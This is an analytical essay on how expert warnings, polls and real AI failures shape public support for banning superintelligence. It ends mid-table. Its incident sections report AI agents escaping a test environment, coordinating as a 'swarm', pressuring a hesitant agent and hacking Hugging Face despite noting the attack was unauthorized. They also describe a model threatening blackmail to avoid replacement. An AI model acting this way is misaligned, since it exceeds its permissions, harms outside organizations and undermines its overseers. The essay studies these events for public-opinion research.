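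Suppose 40 people out of 100 put the risk at 1%, 20 put it at 15% and 40 put it at 55%. All of them hear that experts say 5%, and each moves a quarter of the way toward that number. The first group rises to 2%, the second falls to 12.5% and the third falls to 42.5%, so the average drops from about 25% to 20%. In the earlier example, a ban became the best choice once a person's estimate passed 50%. By that threshold, the ban would lose all 40 of its supporters and gain none. This fits the AI Impacts survey, where the argument from expert opinion did poorly.

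A campaigner could avoid the problem by quoting a more alarmed expert or by leaving out the number, as the best-known expert statement on the subject does.

### The 2023 statement and the people who disagreed with it

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

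Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. These figures measure agreement with the sentence, not the influence of the people who signed it. Many of the 59% may already have held that view, and some may have agreed only because they tend to agree with survey statements.

The responses from people who disagreed are more informative, because another Rethink Priorities survey asked for reasons. In its new sample, 31% (a little over 300 people) disagreed. The researchers sorted their comments by theme, and one comment could fit several themes.

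| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | One respondent's words |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "I think there are much more pressing issues than AI" |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| Humans will stay in control | 9% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
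| AI has benefits | 9% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

Surprisingly few of these people flatly rejected the danger. About 7% of the whole sample said AI wouldn't cause extinction. The total rises to at most 13% if it includes everyone who trusted human control, thought AI incapable or blamed science fiction. Others may have had the same doubts without writing them down, but the most common complaint was about AI's priority relative to other problems.

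The statement may have prompted the complaint that other priorities are more important, because it listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent wrote of AI, "It's not nuclear war bad." Some readers probably took "alongside" to mean that the three dangers were equally important, and others only that AI belonged on the list. Rethink Priorities warns that such comparisons could provoke a backlash, but adds that people who reject them might still support action on AI. Respondents also often mentioned climate change, which wasn't in the statement. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 43% of younger people said other priorities were more important, compared with 28% of older people.

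British data suggest that people find the statement's comparison hard to accept because they think of the other dangers far more readily than AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. Of these adults, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids and other cosmic events, and 9% AI.

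Many respondents who answered "not yet" reasoned that nobody needed to worry now because current AI is weak. That follows only if AI will stay weak for a long time, or if there will be time to respond once it becomes strong. Rethink Priorities notes that this gap in reasoning may surprise people concerned about AI safety. Experts could address both assumptions, but a statement that extinction "should be a global priority" addresses neither. Some of the answers are also outdated. In 2023 one person dismissed AI as "just taking information and rewriting it", and another complained that Siri couldn't take dictation.

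### The warnings of September 2026

Three years later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

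Days later Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, said there was a more than one in ten chance that AI would kill every human within ten years. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then published an essay asking the leading American companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

This sequence is a sort of natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes what people hear and researchers can compare opinion before and after. The comparison works only if a pollster asked the same question both times and nothing else important happened in between.

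Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) comes closest to meeting the first condition. Reuters and the pollster Ipsos had been asking about AI's impact on society since March. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 39% called the impact negative, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on the difference is nearly four points, so the true change could be anywhere from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. The headline's "new high" is accurate, but the warnings may not have contributed to it.

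In the same poll, 69% said they had followed stories about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If the whole three-point rise came from this group, the rise within it was about four points, or about ten at the top of the range.

Quinnipiac University also repeated a question from March in a poll published on September 30. It found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as "little changed."

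Both questions are poor measures of concern about extinction, which was the subject of the warnings. Someone could come to believe that AI might kill everyone by 2036 and still find it mostly helpful in daily life for now, so views of AI's everyday effects could change only a little while fear of extinction changed more. The US polls on extinction used different wording at different dates, so differences between their results may not reflect changes in opinion.

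| After the warnings | An earlier result | Difference in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Politico, September 13–15) | 53% think it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity (Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025) | A "moderate" risk can be much smaller than a "somewhat likely" one |
| 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University, September) | 45% are concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, spring 2026) | A threat to survival need not end in extinction |

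The Politico figures come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and the Yahoo figures from SmarterArticles. Subtracting across the rows gives a rise of 10 points in one case and 28 in the other. Using a different baseline, the 27% of voters who told Jain's pollsters in early summer that extinction from AI was likely, would make the rise to Politico's 63% look larger, at 36 points. None of these numbers measures the effect of the warnings.

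In the Politico poll, which Public First conducted online among 2,064 adults, 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI "almost certain", and another 20% saw a "significant" risk. Only 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. But people who fear for human survival don't all share Hubinger's fear. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing it.

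British polls have the same problem with wording. YouGov had earlier found that 75% of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Two days after Coxon resigned, it asked a different question, whether AI "ending all human life" was a realistic prospect. YouGov concluded that worry was growing in both Britain (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*) and the US (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026, based on a September 18–21 poll). It may well be right, but a rise in worry during those weeks could have had several causes.

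New details about the escape of OpenAI's agents over the summer were still coming out in mid-September, and they could have frightened people even without Coxon. Sanders and Casar also announced their bill that month, and candidates were campaigning for the midterm elections. President Trump, however, called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, according to the Associated Press. That was in the middle of Politico's three days of polling and would have tended to reduce worry. Some of the increase may also predate September, since YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* traces a growing gap between liberals and conservatives back to 2023.

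The warnings did not obviously change opinion on policy much either. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities had found 51% support for a pause on some AI research. The two polls' questions differ too much for the results to show a decline, but there is no sign of a surge. In the Reuters poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same week, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

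A better test would have been to ask the same people the same extinction question in August and late September, and compare those who heard the warnings with similar people who didn't. Even then, people who follow AI news might have grown more worried without the warnings.

### What climate research says about expert agreement

Researchers have tested expert testimony much more thoroughly on climate change than on AI. The standard message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed that people who hear this figure raise their estimate of how many scientists agree, which makes them more convinced and more worried, and therefore more supportive of action.

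In *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017), Dan Kahan reanalyzed the data and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. In his view, the message changed what people thought scientists believed but very little else.

The largest test mostly supports his view on policy, but less so on belief. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people. Telling people that scientists agree on climate change corrected their estimates of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial effect. It strengthened their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and their worry by about 0.05, and it had no detectable direct effect on support for public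 action. A longer message, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, did no better.

It makes sense that the effect shrinks at each step. Someone who has just read "97%" can say how many scientists agree mostly by remembering the number. To change their own belief, they must also trust the scientists, and many already held the belief. If each step passes on a fifth of the previous change, an effect of 0.47 on perceived agreement becomes about 0.09 on belief and 0.02 on policy support. Even an experiment of this size would probably miss an effect of 0.02.

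Support for a policy also depends on how much people think it would cost and whether they think it would work. In the benchmark, news that scientists agree raises *p*, the chance of disaster, but gives people no information about either. For example, a driver can be fully persuaded about climate change and still oppose a fuel tax.

The climate message worked better on people who were less familiar with it and on those who had underestimated how much climate scientists agree, including people who trusted those scientists less. Most people have heard far less about what AI researchers think than about what climate scientists think, so warnings about AI should have more room to inform them.

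Experts don't agree about the risk of extinction from AI the way 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. A campaigner who accurately described expert opinion would have to mention the many researchers who think extinction very unlikely, and doubt among experts can reduce public support. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) found that even a modest amount of dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for such policy.

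Expert disagreement can, at least in logic, support a ban. The 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence until experts agree that it can be built safely, and they clearly have not agreed, which is a reason to keep the prohibition. The campaign could then make the disagreement its message. It is less certain that ordinary people reason this way. They may hear "experts disagree" and conclude, as many apparently did about the environment, that it is too early to act.

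### Whether insiders are more believable

People often give more weight to testimony that goes against the speaker's interests. A tobacco executive who says cigarettes are deadly is more convincing than an anti-smoking campaigner who says the same. By this reasoning, Coxon should be persuasive because he gave up a job at one of the most valuable AI companies, and Hubinger should be fairly persuasive because he was criticizing the industry that pays him.

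Critics usually dismiss industry warnings as marketing, because they make a company's products sound powerful. People may also be suspicious of Amodei's proposal to slow down together, because a company near the front of a race can gain if everyone behind it slows down too.

Most Americans don't seem to think that AI leaders warn of human extinction as a form of marketing. In a Politico poll reported by The Express Tribune, about half thought that leaders who give these warnings genuinely believe them, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful or important.

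Although about half of Americans thought the leaders of AI companies were sincere, Quinnipiac University found that 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none at all. These results are compatible, because building a machine that you sincerely believe could kill everyone gives the public a good reason not to trust you. Some people also believed in the danger without being convinced that the leaders meant what they said. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought the leaders sincere, this group must include at least one American in eight.

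In Britain, too, the big AI firms are unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons dislike them. This dislike probably makes the firms' reassurances less effective than their warnings, because people readily believe bad news about a company they dislike.

How much an insider's resignation should persuade a listener also depends on how many insiders there are. Suppose that 5,000 people work on AI at the leading companies, and that each year one in a thousand of them would resign with a public warning if AI were harmless, and four in a thousand if it were dangerous. A resignation by any particular employee would then be four times as likely if AI were dangerous, which makes it strong evidence. But journalists report whoever happens to quit. Even if AI is harmless, the chance of at least one such resignation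 in a year is over 99%, so hearing that somebody has resigned should barely change anyone's mind. The number of resignations would be informative, because the listener should expect about 5 a year if AI is harmless and about 20 if it is dangerous.

This is a reason to discount Coxon's opinion, but not his report of what his colleagues believe, which outsiders can partly check. Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's essay both supported his report within days. Several insiders with different jobs and incentives describing the same fear are better evidence than one man's resignation, though people who work together also pick up beliefs from each other.

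There is little direct evidence on whether insiders are more persuasive than other people. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. All three run AI companies, so this finding doesn't show how convincing a former employee would be. Researchers could test this by giving randomly assigned groups the same warning, attributed in each group to a different source, such as a chief executive, a former employee or a professor with no stake in the industry. In the experiments on political ads, effects were small whoever sent the message, which suggests that the differences between these sources might be modest.

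Persuading people to trust insiders would not necessarily increase support for a ban. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, but Amodei, Altman and Musk, the most famous of those who spoke out in September, asked for slower development. Someone who deferred to these three completely would want the industry to slow down, but would have no reason from their statements alone to want superintelligence outlawed.

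## How far real failures move people

Many people who worry about AI think only a visible failure, often called a "warning shot", will persuade the public. Focus groups give this some support, since a true story about OpenAI's agents persuaded conservatives when warnings from AI executives had not. But national polls barely moved after the same incident. Polls since the 1970s show that nuclear accidents cut support for nuclear power by 8 to 23 percentage points, though most countries with reactors kept them.

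### Replacing three executives with a story

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first took place on July 28 and 29, the second on August 13 and 20. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial or move a slider up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Researchers average the readings moment by moment to see which sentences people like or dislike, then ask them why. The method is much better at finding weak lines in a speech than at measuring belief, because someone can turn the dial up for a well-told story and forget it within days.

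The first script relied on the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei that conservatives found unconvincing. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now sounded plausible, and many participants were horrified. Engagious had expected familiar complaints, such as lost jobs and data centers, to prepare people for the subject of catastrophe, but it hadn't foreseen needing a real example as well.

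This result is weak evidence. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it ran the rounds two to three weeks apart, while news about AI kept coming. It also changed other parts of the second script, adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did better. Any of these changes could have helped. Removing the executives might also have helped by itself, if conservatives disliked hearing from them.

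Engagious gives no dial scores or group sizes. Focus groups usually have about ten people, so suppose each round included 20 conservatives. If 30% found catastrophe plausible in the first round and 60% in the second, the margin of error on that 30-point rise would be about 29 points. The true uncertainty would be larger, because people in a focus group hear and copy each other. Engagious was also looking for a message in favor of "safety guardrails", and it wrote the opposing script too. Participants found that script's promises about health, food and the economy far-fetched, but the AI industry might write a more convincing one.

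The groups supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, and in the first round they did so whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, but not a ban. The story therefore made catastrophe more believable to people who already supported the proposed rules. The tests can't show whether it would also have made them want stronger measures, such as a ban.

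### What happened at Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network over a weekend. The system had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. The company did not know whose AI it was, and called the police.

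Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and searched for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) adds that agents meant to work alone had been leaving each other messages since May. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". Some noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorized. When one agent hesitated, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found those answers, so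 the break-in did not improve their scores.

Published figures for the size and length of the incident differ, partly because they measure different things. Sanders and Casar spoke of more than 1,000 agents. The evaluation group METR found that roughly 700 directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The sponsors' figure of "nearly two weeks" fits a count starting around July 8, when the agents regained internet access after OpenAI rebuilt the system they had been misusing.

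### Who heard about it

Most people in the August focus groups had never heard of the incident, although OpenAI had admitted responsibility three to four weeks earlier. The groups were too small to give a national figure, but the result suggests that news coverage of a failure is not enough by itself to persuade people. The incident was also public a week before the first round, when conservatives still found catastrophe far-fetched.

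Low awareness could explain why national opinion hardly changed. If, hypothetically, 10% of adults heard about an incident and the share of them who found catastrophe believable rose by 20 percentage points, the national figure would rise by two points. Two polls of 1,000 people each could not reliably detect that change. If half of adults heard about the incident, the national figure would rise by ten points, which the same polls could detect.

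The available polls are consistent with a small effect or none. About the same share of Americans thought AI was developing too fast in October as at the start of June, before the incident, although the two polls were by different pollsters. Most Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in Pew Research Center's late June 2026 survey, so it did not take a spectacular failure to worry them.

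The news may also have led people to fear a similar incident more than a worse one. In an October poll, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger it reports, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Similarly, the flood-plain managers mentioned earlier treated the last flood as the worst they needed to plan for. However, the gap probably existed before the incident. The poll has no earlier figures for comparison, but Americans already ranked scams well above superintelligence in 2025.

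The story reminded people of fiction. Participants in the August groups mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood first. One reader of Hugging Face's announcement commented, unprompted, that the attack was the plot of *Terminator 2*, and another corrected this to *Terminator 3*. If people judge an unfamiliar danger by how easily they can imagine it, a real event that resembles a film may persuade them more than the event or the film would alone. A third reader asked, "If Ai is smart enough to do this, what else can it do." Campaigners need people to ask that question, but nobody has measured how many do.

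### Whether laboratory demonstrations work as well

Real incidents are rare and can hurt people, while researchers can produce demonstrations at any time. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company and read that a newer model would soon replace it. In most runs, Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. If demonstrations like this persuaded people as well as real failures do, campaigners would not need to wait for a disaster.

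No published experiment appears to have compared the two on lay people, and the indirect evidence is weak. The blackmail story came out during the small rise in concern about extinction that YouGov recorded between March and June 2025, but so did much other AI news. Bryson Gillette found that people who knew more about AI were more afraid of it. The knowledge test included behavior that researchers had shown mostly in laboratories, but people who already feared AI may have guessed those answers correctly.

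People have a good reason to discount demonstrations. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 20% of test scenarios and a safe one in 2%. If researchers try one scenario and the model misbehaves, the likelihood ratio is 10, which is strong evidence of danger. But if they try 100 scenarios and publicize any failure, even the safe model has an 87% chance of misbehaving at least once, and the ratio falls to about 1.15. Researchers can solve this by publishing the rate of misbehavior, but news reports often leave it out. Readers who suspect that the researchers kept trying until something went wrong are then right to give the report little weight.

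The Hugging Face incident falls between the two categories. OpenAI had asked its models to hack and had relaxed their safeguards, so a skeptic could say that it arranged the incident. But it did not ask them to attack another company, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. This probably matters to lay people, because an outside victim shows that the hacking went beyond the test.

An experiment could settle fairly cheaply whether a real failure moves people more than a simulated one. Researchers could write one account of agents escaping their restrictions and tell one group that the agents reached only a simulated company, a second group that they reached a real one, and a third group nothing. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between two groups. They should ask about support for a ban as well as how dangerous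 AI seems, since a story could make AI seem more dangerous without changing people's views on what to do about it.

### What nuclear accidents did to opinion

Nuclear power is the best-measured precedent because pollsters asked about it before and after three accidents. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and contaminated much of Europe. In March 2011, a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan.

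CBS News asked Americans repeatedly whether they approved of building more nuclear plants, and Gallup asked whether they favored nuclear energy as a source of electricity. After Fukushima, WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling firms, surveyed about 34,000 people in 47 countries. Its "before" figures rely on people's memories of their earlier views, so they are less reliable than those from CBS and Gallup.

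| Accident | Who supported nuclear power | Before | Soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Americans (CBS News) | 69% (1977) | 46% (1979) |
| Chernobyl | Americans (CBS News) | 46% (1979) | 34% (1986) |
| Fukushima | Americans (CBS News) | 57% (2008) | 43% (March 2011) |
| Fukushima | Japanese (WIN-Gallup International) | 62% | 39% |
| Fukushima | Germans (WIN-Gallup International) | 34% | 26% |
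| Fukushima | All 47 countries (WIN-Gallup International) | 57% | 49% |

These drops are far larger than the effect of reading a paragraph about AI risk, although the accidents may not have caused all of the change. American support for nuclear power was already falling before Three Mile Island, and the first two CBS polls were nearly two years apart. The polls before and after Chernobyl were seven years apart.

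Some effects lasted much longer than others. In the United States, Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap's 1994 review of three decades of polls describes a lasting shift from majority support for new nuclear plants in the 1970s to majority opposition in the 1980s. A CBS poll found 57% support in 2008, still below the 1977 level. Fukushima had a much briefer effect on Americans, if any. Gallup found 57% in favor of nuclear energy just before the accident and 57% again a year later.

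American support for nuclear power then fell to 44% in 2016, with no new accident, and recovered to 61% by 2025. Gallup suggested that support fell because cheap gasoline made people see less need for other sources of energy. If so, a change in what people thought they would lose without nuclear power had a bigger long-run effect on American opinion than a triple meltdown abroad. The same could happen with AI, since a ban would seem like a bigger loss to people who rely on AI at work than to people who get little from it.

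Distance from the accident seems to matter too. Wouter Poortinga and colleagues compared Britain and Japan before and after Fukushima. British attitudes stayed fairly stable, while the Japanese lost much of their trust in nuclear power and its regulators. The Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun did not find a majority in favor of restarting reactors until 2023, twelve years after the accident. Michael Siegrist and Vivianne Visschers surveyed the same several hundred Swiss people before and after the accident. Support for nuclear power fell only moderately, and people's earlier views strongly predicted their later ones, which suggests that most interpreted the accident in light of what they already thought.

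### Why Germany closed its plants

Support for nuclear power in Germany fell eight points after Fukushima, as the table shows, the same as the average for all 47 countries. But German support was much lower to begin with, and the country already had a plan to phase out nuclear power. The Green party, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear protests of the 1970s, had helped pass it into law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government postponed the plant closures in 2010, against considerable opposition.

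Three days after the tsunami struck Fukushima in March 2011, Angela Merkel suspended her government's decision to extend the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors and ordered the oldest ones to shut down. Later that month, the Greens won the leadership of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed for almost six decades. In June, parliament voted by a large majority to close every plant by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis. *German exceptionalism* (Jahn and Korolczuk, 2012) attributes the phase-out largely to competition between parties. A strong Green party could take votes from the conservatives, who therefore had an interest in removing nuclear power as an issue.

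France had the same news but got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with less than a quarter in Germany, so closing its plants would have cost far more. In Britain, the two largest parties both supported new reactors. Italy's voters turned against nuclear power in referendums after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima. Switzerland banned new reactors but let the existing ones run, a compromise that campaigners for an AI ban might study.

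Bans prompted by an accident don't always last. A year after the Three Mile Island accident, Sweden held a referendum in which every option included an eventual phase-out of nuclear power, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. By 2010, Sweden had closed two of its twelve reactors, and parliament voted that year to allow new reactors to replace old ones.

A ban does not always require an accident. In November 1978, four months before the Three Mile Island accident, Austrians narrowly voted against opening a finished nuclear plant, and their parliament then prohibited nuclear power. California had passed a partial ban in 1976, forbidding new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste permanently. Like the 2025 statement against superintelligence, the California law sets a condition for lifting the ban instead of a date. However, the campaigns behind both nuclear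 bans could point to physical reactors and real waste.

### When an event changes policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States to learn why some disasters lead to new laws and others don't. He describes a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, so officials and industry have little chance to influence how the public hears about it.

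A disaster draws attention to a problem, which gives an opportunity to groups that already wanted change and puts defenders of the current rules at a disadvantage, but it does not produce a law by itself. Birkland found that earthquakes led to discussion of prevention because scientists and engineers had organized to demand it. No comparable group had organized around hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

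The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a clear example of a disaster that moved Congress to act. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills. In 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska, and television viewers saw seabirds covered in oil. The next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made shippers liable for more of the damage and required double hulls on tankers but did not ban tankers. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island produced no images as vivid, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power could keep arguing about whether it had hurt anyone.

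The Hugging Face incident fits Birkland's description only in part.

| Feature of a focusing event | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes for the public, though the agents had been misbehaving since May |
| Rare | It seemed so in July, less so by late September |
| Harmful, or a sign of worse to come | Little direct harm, but a plausible sign of worse |
| Affects a particular place or group | Mainly one technology company |
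| Everyone learns at about the same time | Partly, since important details came out in stages over several weeks |

AI incidents may lose their rarity faster than any other feature. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems on three occasions. By September 26, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) was citing an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Rationally, a high count should worry people more than a single case, but people may get used to news that arrives every week, as they have to data breaches.

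The incident also had no victim people could picture, unlike the suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. But the groups Birkland considers essential were ready. Campaigners had been asking for a ban since the previous year, and two members of Congress introduced one within two months of OpenAI's admission.

### The dispute over warning shots

OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", but people who had been waiting for one disagree about what it achieved. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still predicts that politicians and the public will crush the companies once the danger becomes real, which is partly why its writer used to think extinction unlikely. The post says the incident might prompt them to act, but concedes that society is "mostly not waking up". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* was also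 gloomy about how few people seemed ready to face the implications.

The first way a failure can fall short of producing a ban is that nobody recognizes it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the resulting outage in July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool also raised an alert on June 27. The public found out because the agents attacked an outside company, which noticed the attack and made it public. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, people might have learned about it much later or never. Rules that require companies to report incidents would therefore give campaigners more warning shots to point to.

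People can also stop recognizing a warning sign after it appears. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* complains that skeptics used to say AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars of computing power, and that companies then got it by ordinary means. If each new ability seems unremarkable once it exists, people may keep raising their threshold for alarm.

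People who agree that something went wrong may still blame the company instead of the technology. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the tale of machines going rogue the wrong story and a distraction. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the agents were following a logical path in a system that did not properly restrict them, and that panicked commentators had uncritically accepted the industry's account of how powerful its products are.

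Higgins has a point about the restrictions, since OpenAI admits to missed signals and relaxed safeguards. His claim that this was not really "hacking" is harder to accept. The agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws, and Hugging Face, which has no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, described an intrusion into its network. The agents can be dangerous even if OpenAI was also negligent.

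In the threshold model, the choice between them can change which policy a person prefers. Suppose the incident raises the estimate of the person in the starting case from 20% to 33%. The ban's advantage over standards rises from 4 to about 6.7, which is less than its extra cost of 10, so the person still prefers standards. If the incident also convinces them that standards would remove only 50% of the risk instead of 70%, because a leading company failed to notice what its own agents were doing, the advantage becomes about 13 and they switch to a ban. Someone who concludes that OpenAI only needed better security would instead have more faith in standards.

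So far, the response has mostly been to fix problems. OpenAI tightened its internal security, restricted its agents' internet access and expanded its monitoring. Marcus complained in late September that the Trump administration had opened no investigation. Days later, the president met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News. The public also seems to lean toward fixes. Quinnipiac University found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. After Three Mile Island, the United States likewise tightened its rules and did not ban reactors. Utilities stopped ordering new ones anyway, mostly because of rising costs and weak demand, which had begun to reduce orders before the accident.

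Some people fear that failures will divide the public before they persuade it. The LessWrong post *AI scares and changing public beliefs* warned of this well before the incident, citing the climate debate, in which half the American public became more skeptical as the scientific evidence got stronger. Worry about AI is starting to show a similar divide. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives' concern about AI has barely changed, whereas many conservatives became less worried about the climate.

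This doesn't contradict the focus group result. Most of the participants had not heard of the incident until Engagious told them about it, and an incident can't change the minds of people who haven't heard of it. A campaign would have to tell the public about it too, but outside a focus group, conservatives would also hear that the president calls the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

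## Whether everyday harms persuade better than extinction

Some campaigners expect warnings about everyday harms, such as lost jobs and children attached to chatbots, to win over more people than warnings about extinction. In the main test of this idea, Americans found messages about jobs and children the most compelling and messages about extinction the least, but the test did not measure whether any message changed anyone's mind. In other experiments, warnings about job losses increased demand for government action, but none of these experiments included a question about a ban on superintelligence.

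### The case against talking about extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the most detailed case for emphasizing everyday harms. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI. They and their co-authors accept that AI could cause human extinction, but argue for three psychological reasons that talking about extinction will not build a mass movement.

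People avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their existing worldview. If the theory is right, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would get people's attention but also make them look for reasons to dismiss it.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but even well-educated people tend to guess far less. So a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself may seem unrealistic to them.

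People engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, a pattern called the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so it is harder to relate to than losing a child, which most parents can imagine.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film that influenced public opinion on nuclear war, is a counterexample to the claim that everyday harms persuade better than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, people can engage with mass death when they can picture it, and the main problem for AI campaigners is that the public can't picture how AI would cause it.

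### What the message test measured

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A theme scored well if people often picked its messages as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

| Theme | Result | Who responded most |
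|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
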